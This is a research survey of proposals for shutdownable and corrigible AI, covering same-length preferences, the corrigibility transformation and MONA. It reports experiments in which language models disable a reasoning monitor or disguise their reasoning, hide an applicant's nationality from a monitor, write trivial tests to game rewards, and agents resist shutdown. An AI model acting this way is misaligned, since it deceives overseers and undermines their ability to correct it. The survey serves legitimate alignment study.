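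Hubinger later defended a broader version of the idea in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), arguing that a myopic agent's goal should concern only its own action, not what that action leads to. For example, an agent might try to choose the chess move that a particular grandmaster would choose. It would have to think many moves ahead to do this well, but it wouldn't care who won. In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that a plan with carefully chosen distant effects has to come from reasoning about distant effects, however the designers describe the system's parts. Another commenter, dxu, added that an agent able to copy someone's useful planning would also copy their deception.

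Hubinger agreed with dxu and said the solution was to imitate something that isn't deceptive. This seems right, but an imitator with no preference of its own about the outcome is still only as safe as whatever it imitates. Hubinger also conceded that the group of people he had in mind probably wouldn't be capable enough for the hardest tasks, so he would need more powerful goals of the same kind.

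### No preference between a short run and a long one

An agent can care about the future and still have no reason to resist shutdown if it never compares futures of different lengths. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown.

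Suppose an agent collects coins. It prefers 6 coins in 10 steps to 5 coins in 10 steps, but it has no preference between 5 coins in 10 steps and 50 coins in 20 steps. This is different from liking the two equally. If it liked them equally, adding one coin to either option would make it prefer that option, but this agent would still have no preference.

Suppose the agent will be shut down after either 10 or 20 steps, with a 50% chance of each. It expects to collect 5 coins if the run is short and 12 if it is long. It could give up one coin to interfere with the off switch, which would raise the chance of a long run to 90%.

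| | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Pay to interfere | 4 | 11 | 10.3 |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins would pay one to interfere with the switch and delay its shutdown. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with other short runs, and long runs only with other long runs. Paying leaves it with one coin fewer in both comparisons, so it leaves the switch alone. For the same reason, it wouldn't pay to be shut down sooner.

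Most real choices are more complicated, because an action may help if the agent runs for a short time and hurt if it runs for longer. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a principle called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. The agent can then weigh gains at one length against losses at another, but still has no reason to accept a loss in order to change those probabilities.

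Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose an agent has been ordered to shut down but has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. If it prepares to continue, it loses one coin if the shutdown works and gains three if it fails. An agent that gives equal weight to the shorter and longer runs will prepare, even though the coin is almost certainly wasted. Hudson concludes that the design can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility. This is a serious objection to an agent that ignores probabilities completely, since nearly every shutdown has some small chance of failing.

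*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward called DReST for training agents this way. The agent plays the same small game many times, and its reward shrinks when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version with two rounds and two possible lengths, the agent gets 1 per round for playing as well as possible, but only 0.9 in the second round if it repeats the first round's length. Always choosing the same length earns it 1.9 in total. If it can't see what it chose before, its best strategy is to choose each length half the time, which earns 1.95 on average.

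Thornley and colleagues compare the coins an agent collects only with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, so a longer run doesn't score higher just because it offers more coins. They measure usefulness, which is how well the agent does for the lengths it chooses, and neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose every length. They found that simple agents in gridworlds learned to be both useful and neutral.

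In the gridworlds, an agent can step on a button to delay the end of the game. If the game has two possible lengths, an agent that this training has made perfectly neutral will still delay the end half the time. Proponents hope that resisting shutdown in the real world will always require an agent to give something up, and that a neutral agent won't do so. If resistance required no sacrifice, neutrality would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

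Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to neural-network agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thorstad describes the gridworld agents' usefulness and neutrality as near-optimal. According to the team's own post, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the new reward improved usefulness by 11% and 18% in two comparisons. For language models, training roughly halved the chance that a model would influence its own shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These results are encouraging but much less complete than the gridworld ones, since people still couldn't count on either model to stop.

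Better tests may show how well this holds up on real work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley helped write, introduces a way to insert a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks. The agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. The method works with almost any recorded task, so it could overcome Thorstad's complaint that the best-known shutdown experiment used only one task. The researchers also analyse the reasons agents give for carrying on, such as putting the task first, and how easily agents can tell they are being tested.

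### A goal that accepts being changed

Hudson's own design starts from a warning about myopia. A designer could set γ to 0 and still get long-term work from an agent by immediately rewarding each action for its predicted long-run value. But in the off-switch example with γ = 0.9, disabling the switch had a long-run value of 9, while leaving it alone had a value of 5.5. A myopic agent that received those values as immediate rewards would also disable the switch, because doing so earns the higher reward, even if the agent had no interest in surviving.

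The corrigibility transformation changes the score. It starts with almost any goal G and builds a new one in four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse an order to shut down or change its goal. Every action now includes a decision to accept or refuse such orders.
2. Predict the long-run value of each action under G, on the assumption that the agent refuses.
3. Reward the agent by that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses.
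4. Add a small bonus δ if it accepts.

In symbols, the reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δ · [1 if the agent accepts, 0 if it refuses],

where Q_G is the predicted long-run value under the original goal. The new goal has γ = 0, so this reward is all the agent considers.

In the off-switch example, suppose γ = 0.9 for the original goal and the bonus is 1. If the agent leaves the switch alone and refuses to shut down, it gets 1 now and later rewards worth 9, for a total of 10.

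| Choice | Long-run value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch, accept shutdown | 5.5 | 11 |
| Disable the switch, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the switch alone and accepts shutdown. Disabling the switch is never worth the effort, because the agent's score already assumes that it can refuse shutdown without any effort. This holds at every γ below 1, however heavily the original goal weights the future. The design also avoids the problem utility indifference had with the coin toss. Hudson's agent considers heads and tails alike, so it gains nothing by building an arm that presses the button on tails.

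Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't directly value keeping itself unchanged. The new goal gives the agent no reason to prevent changes that people request through designated channels. Until someone requests a change, the agent does as well by the original goal as an ordinary agent would. This claim about performance assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. The assumption would fail if people treated agents differently because of their goals, though Hudson expects people to be more helpful to a corrigible agent. No other corrigible goal could do better by the original goal's standards. The agent will also let people interrupt an action halfway through.

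The guarantee does not hold when the agent gives up nothing by interfering. It then has no reason to avoid disabling the switch, and a simple myopic agent is indifferent in the same case. Hudson advises building the channels so that the agent always has to give something up to disrupt them. The agent could also block an order as an unintended side effect of its work, or do serious damage before anyone gives one. The agent also needs a way to refuse without losing anything, which seems risky because a system that failed to learn the new goal could use it.

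Hudson first tested the design in a gridworld where two tiles on the way to the target could shut the agent down. One was an official shutdown channel, which the agent should respect, and the other was not. Each tile worked 90% of the time unless the agent pressed a button to disable it. With the official tile active, agents trained on the new goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, depending on whether the other tile was already off. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it less than 10% of the time. Forbidding the agent to refuse did not solve the problem, because those agents disabled the official tile in 63% and 80% of runs.

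In the second test, agents earned reward for picking any fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an order to switch to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Agents trained on the new goal accepted the change in 95% to 98% of cases, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, even though they then picked fewer ripe fruit too. Giving agents a large reward for accepting worked almost as well as Hudson's method when fruit was plentiful, but less well when it was scarce.

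These tests support the central claim that agents will find another way to avoid correction if designers only ban the obvious one. A third test, on language models, is less informative. Hudson told three models to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost nothing. But the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", and they may have just followed that instruction. Hudson didn't test a plain request to leave the monitor on.

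### How a myopic agent can still act for the future

Xu and Hubinger list several ways that even an agent with γ = 0 might end up not pressing the button. One is that the agent might reason that its earlier and later selves think just as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it doesn't press, its predecessor probably didn't either, so it gets 0. This reasoning, which philosophers call superrationality, leads the agent to cooperate with its other selves for entirely selfish reasons.

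Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button makes every agent after step 1,000 lose 10, and the agent doesn't know what step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the 1 it would gain. An agent that doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment might behave well for a similar reason.

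In a stranger case, an agent chooses between two buttons. The first ends the game and gives the agent a reward of 1, while the second takes 1 from the agent and gives its predecessor 10. The first seems clearly better for the agent, but it might press the second if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. Pressing the second button could then improve its chances of existing. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed AI could defer to the goals of its earlier versions in the same way.

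They conclude that such an agent is too clever, and suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that used it would betray copies of itself, break deals with agents it couldn't communicate with, and always be certain which agent it was and what time it was. It would refuse the bargain with its predecessor, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Ordinary causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but not the last, because agents that keep such bargains often do better, which gives a causal agent that can rewrite itself a reason to become one of them.

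The designs address different problems on this list. Xu and Hubinger suggest that BoMAI might avoid both superrationality and doubts about time because it plans with only one world-model. The table includes another problem they raise, that a myopic agent might interfere with the source of its reward.

| Problem | BoMAI | Lonely causal decision theory | Same-length preferences | Corrigibility transformation |
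|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with its other selves | May avoid it | Mostly avoids it, but can share a project with its later self | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Behaving well in case this is a test | May avoid it | Avoids it if it recognises the overseer as an agent | Won't pay to avoid shutdown | Won't pay to avoid correction |
| Building an agent that isn't restrained | A successor outside would act too late to help | No reason to, if it recognises the successor as an agent | No guarantee, though exact copies would share its preferences | An extended version penalises it |
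| Interfering with its reward | Avoids outside interference in the long run, but can mislead the operator | No reason to influence a human judge, or to please one | Not addressed | The reward arrives before any interference could affect it |

Hudson's extension for successors is the most explicit answer to the third problem, but it needs a known list of actions that would create uncorrectable agents. The penalty for taking those actions is larger than anything the agent could gain from them. The agent can also refuse, without penalty, changes to any agents it builds, which removes its reason for making them hard to correct. Hudson suggests that the list could start with training a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. An agent smarter than its designers might find a way to build an uncorrectable successor using actions that aren't on the list.

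None of these designs can rely on myopia alone, because a myopic agent can still have a bad goal. Xu and Hubinger's simplest example is an agent whose only goal is to avoid pressing the button. It gives no weight to the future, but it behaves exactly like an agent that is waiting for a larger reward. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. An agent could even have the immediate goal of doing well in training, and so behave perfectly there without sharing its designers' aims. Xu and Hubinger think this is unlikely in practice, because the goal seems more complicated than most training objectives and they doubt that gradual improvements in training would lead to it.

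## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Most of the designs so far give the agent a short-sighted rule for making decisions. A designer can instead make the training short-sighted, so that it reinforces each action based only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of where the action will lead. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer approves of each step.

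Much of this idea comes from Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest after careful thought. Approval here means the overseer's rating of a proposed action before seeing its results. If the overseer would object to the agent disabling its off switch, the agent leaves the switch alone, however much disabling it would help with the task.

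Other researchers later began to reward AI systems for the individual steps of a solution as well as for the final answer, and called this process supervision. In a June 2025 interview, Filan's *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, David Lindner of Google DeepMind says that some people had used the term for training that judged each step separately. It then drifted towards meaning any training with rewards for steps, even if those rewards were added up over the whole task. Adding them up lets rewards for later steps reinforce earlier ones, which Lindner and his colleagues wanted to prevent. They called their own version myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) and published it in January 2025.

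### Cutting the link to later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. These hacks are often harder to notice than one-step hacks, because an early step can interfere with how people judge a later one, or lead to situations unfamiliar to them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a_t in situation s_t that maximises the expected value of

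r(s_t, a_t) + γ · r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² · r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …,

where r is the reward at each step. If a step earns nothing itself but makes a large reward possible later, training reinforces it. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single number:

r(s_t, a_t) + A(s_t, a_t),

where A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

For example, suppose an AI research assistant is choosing its first action on a long project. None of its options earns anything immediately.

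| First action | Reward now | Reward later | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the data for errors | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Alter the script that grades the project | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training with γ close to 1 favours altering the script, because that leads to the highest reward. Setting γ to 0 without adding approval would give the assistant no reason to prefer any of the three options. MONA favours checking the data, because the overseer can see why that would help. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that altering the script is cheating, as long as they find it less promising than checking the data.

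The method requires few new techniques. Farquhar and colleagues let a language model attempt the whole task, split the record of each attempt into one-step pieces, add the approval to each piece if the reward doesn't already include it, and run an ordinary training algorithm on the pieces.

The MONA paper also proves a simple result about incentives, using a diagram of what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the agent's score. Under ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a hack for later, but it can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

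### Two tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks designed to encourage a multi-step hack. The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could reinforce the first step.

In the coding task, the model read a description of a programming problem and wrote ten test cases for it. A second copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct. The model then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The setup imitates work that people can judge only with the AI's help. The model could hack the reward by writing tests that were correct but far too easy.

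Ordinary training produced this hack after about 500 steps. When asked for a program to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it tended to write programs that always returned the same value. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. This pattern held across ten runs of each method.

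It isn't obvious why MONA worked here. Filan pointed out that easy tests are still correct, so the rater should reward them as much as thorough ones in the first step. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His team never tried a rater that judged correctness alone. He argued, reasonably, that a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. But the result then depends on the first step of the hack looking at least slightly worse than honest work. If the two looked equally good, MONA would give the model no reason to prefer one over the other.

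In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 for a right decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality. It could hack the task by hiding the applicant's nationality from the monitor in the summary and using it in the decision.

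Under ordinary training, the model scored well above this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, so it must have been using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and its performance didn't change when the researchers made the same edit. They ran each method five times.

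MONA still rewards the second step for using any trace of nationality that survives in the summary. Filan asked why the model hadn't learned to do this. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough, and said the model might learn to if they optimised harder. He thought accidental traces were more likely to matter here, where the secret is a single fact, than in a task where the agent has to pass on a lot of information.

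About three months after publication, the team released a revised paper with further results. In one run of the loan task, they had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training began. If so, the penalty didn't teach it to hide the information, and removing the monitor wouldn't have made it more open.

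The team also checked whether the loan hack needed two steps. They gave the ordinarily trained model's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini, which then made the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the hack mostly exploited how any copy of Gemini would read the summaries. Later the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that training had taught it to coordinate the two steps.

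Another test was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but didn't keep it up, and they ended up bidding similarly under both methods.

### Following the camera hack

The third task was a gridworld based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. The game ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for every step. It can hack the reward by blocking the camera with a box, so that the game continues after the first box goes in and the agent can push in the second.

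Ordinary training leads to this hack because the hack earns more reward. Suppose the agent could push in one box in 6 steps, for a total reward of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, or block the camera and push in both boxes in 16 steps, for a total of 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. Ordinary training would reinforce every step of the second plan, including the push that blocks the camera.

MONA scores only the next move. In this task, the approval for a move is the reward that a well-behaved expert, who pushes in one box and stops, would earn from the new position. Suppose that after a move towards the hole, the expert would need 5 more steps and earn 0.95. A move towards the camera is a detour, after which the expert would need 7 steps and earn 0.93. Subtracting the 0.01 penalty for the move itself gives scores of 0.94 and 0.92, so the agent heads for the hole. The second box doesn't affect the scores, because the expert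 wouldn't push it in even if the camera were blocked.

The formula protects the camera only by giving the agent no reason to block it, and doesn't discourage the hack itself. If someone else had already blocked the camera and the agent was standing behind the second box, pushing that box in would earn 1 immediately, and MONA would favour doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues found what this reasoning predicts. A MONA agent learned to push in one box. They then let the agent count actual rewards over more steps before relying on approval. Once it could look far enough ahead to connect blocking the camera with the second box, it learned the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it learned the hack. Nobody will know in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes in a real task, so designers would have to guess cautiously.

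The expert in this task was perfect, which Lindner admitted was cheating, since the agent could have just imitated it. The team therefore added random errors to the approval. With large errors, an agent that looked one step ahead often failed at the task, but one that looked somewhat further ahead could still succeed without hacking. Lindner told Filan that this surprised him more than anything else in the gridworld. He also agreed that random errors are a mild test. People tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a consistent mistake that favoured the first step of a hack would be more dangerous.

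MONA might have worked partly by steering the agent away from ever trying the hack. To test this, one experiment started training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so the method can remove a hack that the agent already knows.

In March 2026, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* quantified the difference for neural networks. The ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did the task properly in 7.7%. The MONA agent, trained with ideal approval, hacked in 0% and did the task properly in 99.9%. These figures come from data the MONA team had released rather than a new training run, so they confirm the team's reported results but aren't an independent replication.

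Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. He trained one simple model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The hack, which involves a camera, is more complicated than pushing a box into a hole, so an agent that can barely do the task can't be expected to manage the hack. Heath makes the same point, and says that longer training could produce either a competent agent or a new hack. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

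### Hacks that fit within one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that earn reward immediately. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each of its own tests and printed the expected answer, although Lindner told Filan that this was more common under ordinary training. The team discouraged it with a small penalty for long programs. MONA also can't stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating.

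Lindner thinks the usual way of training chatbots from human ratings is already almost MONA, because people normally rate one reply at a time. The difference matters more for agents that work for a long time. Developers might let an agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach looks sensible, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result.

Farquhar and colleagues say each step should be no longer than people can evaluate accurately, and safely shorter than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. For an agent much more capable than people, this could mean very short steps. They argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, so it helps to turn the harder problem into the easier one. This is plausible for a program that prints memorised answers, which a reader can spot, but less so for a long, technical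 argument that contains one misleading claim.

Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't prove that shorter horizons are always safer. For example, an agent might have to choose between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91. The more short-sighted agent did better by luck, and an agent could stumble into a hack in the same way if the first step happened to bring a high reward. They think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because few long-term hacks should be that easy to find by accident.

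### Approval that depends on results

The overseer could try to make better forecasts by checking what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and approval depended on whether the decision was right. The hack came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality, even though the copy wasn't learning anything and couldn't cooperate deliberately.

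Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of forming the approval, which they rank roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms the approval | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could finish the task after this action | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent may gain by misleading the overseer |
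| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward from a hack and not mention the hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | An accurate simulator recreates the incentives of ordinary training |
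| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | This is ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and used it in the two language-model tasks. The prediction market is the most instructive case because it could mislead the overseer even though consulting better forecasters sounds like an improvement. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary secretly revealed the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see only the high prediction and approve the summary.

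### How much the overseer can foresee

MONA can produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. Suppose a human expert would normally choose an action worth 5, but another action would be worth 7 if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that imitated the expert would get 5. A MONA agent whose approval came from an accurate forecast of the expert's results would choose the second action and get 7, and it could make a similar improvement at every later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly in this way does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward.

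Now suppose a third action would be worth only 3 if the expert took over, but 20 if the agent followed it with something the expert would never think of. MONA would train the agent not to take it. This is how MONA keeps the agent from blocking the camera, but it also rules out some excellent plans, because nothing in the training distinguishes them from hacks.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be excellent, and they think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts this. He says commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and that some openings discovered by AI are better examples, since people often have to play on for about ten moves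 to see why they work. He suggests training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. This would test MONA's limits much better than any of the paper's three tasks, where hacking was the main way to earn more reward.

Lindner is optimistic because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. He says he often reads research proposals that he recognises as excellent but wouldn't have come up with. An agent trained on the judgement of many good researchers might therefore become much better at research than any of them. He doesn't claim it would match the best agent ordinary training could produce with a well-specified reward. He also expects good approval to be expensive to collect, probably costing more than the simpler training would save.

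In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought those systems could do only limited harm, and that closer monitoring was a better first response to reward hacking. They wanted the method ready for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, although by then commercial pressure might favour training over long horizons. Lindner told Filan that nobody would really build a coding agent the way the paper did, and that he most wanted to see more realistic tests.

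### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that approval good enough to train a capable agent would bring back the dangers of a long horizon. To rate an action, an overseer has to predict its outcome and judge how good that outcome would be. If the overseer mistakenly judges an outcome to be good, the agent will earn approval for every step towards it.

Ngo's simplest case is an overseer who approves of actions that seem likely to lead to more berries. As in Hudson's warning about rewarding a myopic agent for long-run value, an accurate overseer would approve of gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and the agent would learn to do both. A less accurate overseer might not approve of those actions, but also wouldn't help the agent much in collecting berries. Ngo thinks the safety of most possible approval signals is no advantage if none of the safe ones produces the behaviour people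 want.

Ngo also thought that approval would take people a lot of effort for little benefit. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving a reward, but an overseer who gives approval has to judge the email immediately. He argued that if people are going to assess outcomes anyway, they might as well assess the real ones.

MONA's loan experiment is a good answer to this last point, because it shows what can happen when approval depends on real outcomes. Another reply is that an overseer can consider more than the number of berries. If the agent started taking over farmland by force, an overseer who understood what was happening could disapprove, however many berries the plan would yield, whereas a reward that counted berries would keep reinforcing the plan. The overseer also judges each action, so a dangerous plan has to get past the overseer at every step,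 while under ordinary training one large mistaken reward at the end can reinforce all the steps.

The harder case is a plan that the overseer misjudges. Filan put a version of Ngo's argument to Lindner using the example of an AI that has to write a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a deceptive policy could get the highest possible score under MONA. But he replied that training is unlikely to produce it, because training improves an agent gradually and the first steps towards a hack will usually look strange or pointless to someone who doesn't know what they are for.

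Filan wasn't fully convinced. He imagined an AI that designs chemicals and happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and easy to please. The overseer foresees rating the chemical highly later, and so rates it highly now. Each slightly stronger version would then earn a little more approval, and gradual training would find the hack without any long-term planning by the AI. Lindner couldn't say why this wouldn't happen in Filan's example. He thought such cases would be rare, and that an overseer who saw a forecast of the whole sequence would be more suspicious than one who had already taken the chemical.

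In Filan's account, MONA is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward, or if the overseer foresees it and understands the bad way it would come about. It fails when the overseer foresees the reward but not the method. Lindner finds this case hard to imagine when someone thinks a plan through personally, though he agrees that a prediction market could produce it. Filan's best example is delegation. The agent might set up a company or write a program to achieve some result, and the overseer could correctly expect the result without knowing how the company or program would achieve it. A rule against approving such steps would be hard to apply, since even asking a friend for help is a kind of delegation.

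This is a serious problem, because capable agents will probably delegate a lot. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest when approval comes from forecasts that the overseer trusts but can't explain, and much weaker when the overseer approves a step only if they can follow how it leads to a good result. Farquhar and colleagues recommend something close to the second policy, and accept that it will rule out some of the agent's best ideas. Whether the agent is still useful depends on how many valuable plans people can recognise but not invent, which none of the experiments measured.

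## Do caution and short horizons survive training?

MONA lets designers control what training reinforces, but gives them much less control over the trained network's aims. Training depends only on how networks behave on the training tasks, and networks with different aims can behave alike there. A system that acts short-sighted or cautious in training might therefore not stay that way in situations nobody tried.

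### Three kinds of short horizon

A training signal is short-sighted if rewards for later steps can't reinforce earlier ones. A system has short-sighted aims if it gives no weight to anything beyond the time limit, even in situations unlike those in training. Its behaviour is short-sighted if it doesn't work towards distant results in practice. Some of these can be true without the others.

| Case | Training signal | Aims | Behaviour in deployment |
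|---|---|---|---|
| The design works as intended | Short | Short | Short |
| An overseer approves each step of a long plan | Short | Short | Long |
| A goal outgrows its training | Short | Long | Long, once an opportunity comes up |
| An agent waits for a better moment | Short | Long | Short, for now |
| A model trained on long tasks gives up easily | Long | Unclear | Short |

The waiting agent is the most dangerous because its behaviour gives people no warning. Xu and Hubinger's test might not expose it. The test offers a button that gives 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A system with short-sighted aims presses the button, but a far-sighted system might also press it if it expected people to retrain it for refusing.

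### How long-term aims could get through

Training at γ = 0 removes a long-term aim only if acting on that aim lowers reward. Suppose the button appears in one training episode in 1,000. A patient policy that refuses to press it scores an average of 0.001 less per episode than a myopic one, and if the button never appears, the two score the same. The result then depends on what the network tends to learn, and Ngo and colleagues expect it to learn goals that extend beyond the scope of its training.

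This shows that short-sighted training permits long-term aims, but it is weaker evidence that such training would produce them, because concern for the future doesn't increase a policy's reward if it never affects the policy's behavior. Training on long tasks, by contrast, directly rewards planning ahead.

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes training as sculpting an AI's desires to fit its reward more and more closely. If the AI sometimes gains by breaking a rule without being caught, further training makes it increasingly willing to break rules when it can go unnoticed. A designer could stop updating the desires before this happens, but the AI would then have to apply half-formed desires to new situations. Byrnes thinks both options look bad and has no solution.

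An AI might also protect its desires from further training by avoiding situations that would change them. Byrnes compares this to his own refusal to smoke in case he becomes addicted. He considers such self-protection a very strong default but not inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their own desires over the decades. The motive applies mainly to desires about the distant future, so a system with truly short-sighted aims would mostly lack it. The order of training could therefore matter, because an AI that forms long-term aims first may avoid later training that would have shortened them.

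### Selection across training runs

Developers often train several versions of a system, drop the weak ones and continue with the strong ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this selection can undo myopia even when every version trains with γ = 0. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, but the learner acts as though it wouldn't. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to influence the future.

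In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always earns more in the current round, while cooperating improves the agent's reward in the next. An agent with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) should therefore defect every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly changes every learner's training settings. Many agents then learned to cooperate with their future selves, although the rewards and discount factor stayed the same.

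Xu and Hubinger's button example shows why. Within a single run at γ = 0, training favours pressing, which earns 1 immediately. But each press also lowers the next episode's reward by 10, so an agent that always presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 in every episode after the first, while one that never presses gets 0. Any comparison between the two therefore favours the one that never presses, even a comparison based only on the latest episode.

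In another of their tests, the learner took no actions in the usual sense and only predicted two random numbers. Each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training led learners to guess zero. With population-based training, they often guessed above 0.5, which made the current guess worse but the next prediction easier.

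Krueger and colleagues also found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed their tests. An agent can fail this way if it has no record of its last choice and tends to repeat it. Suppose it repeats its last choice 90% of the time and presses the button half the time overall. When it presses, its average reward is 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. When it doesn't, the average is −0.1 × 10 = −1. Pressing always adds 1 to the immediate reward, but an agent that only compares the averages will learn not to press.

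As a remedy, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked in both tests but failed in a simulated news feed, where population-based training had produced recommenders that changed users' interests earlier, faster and more.

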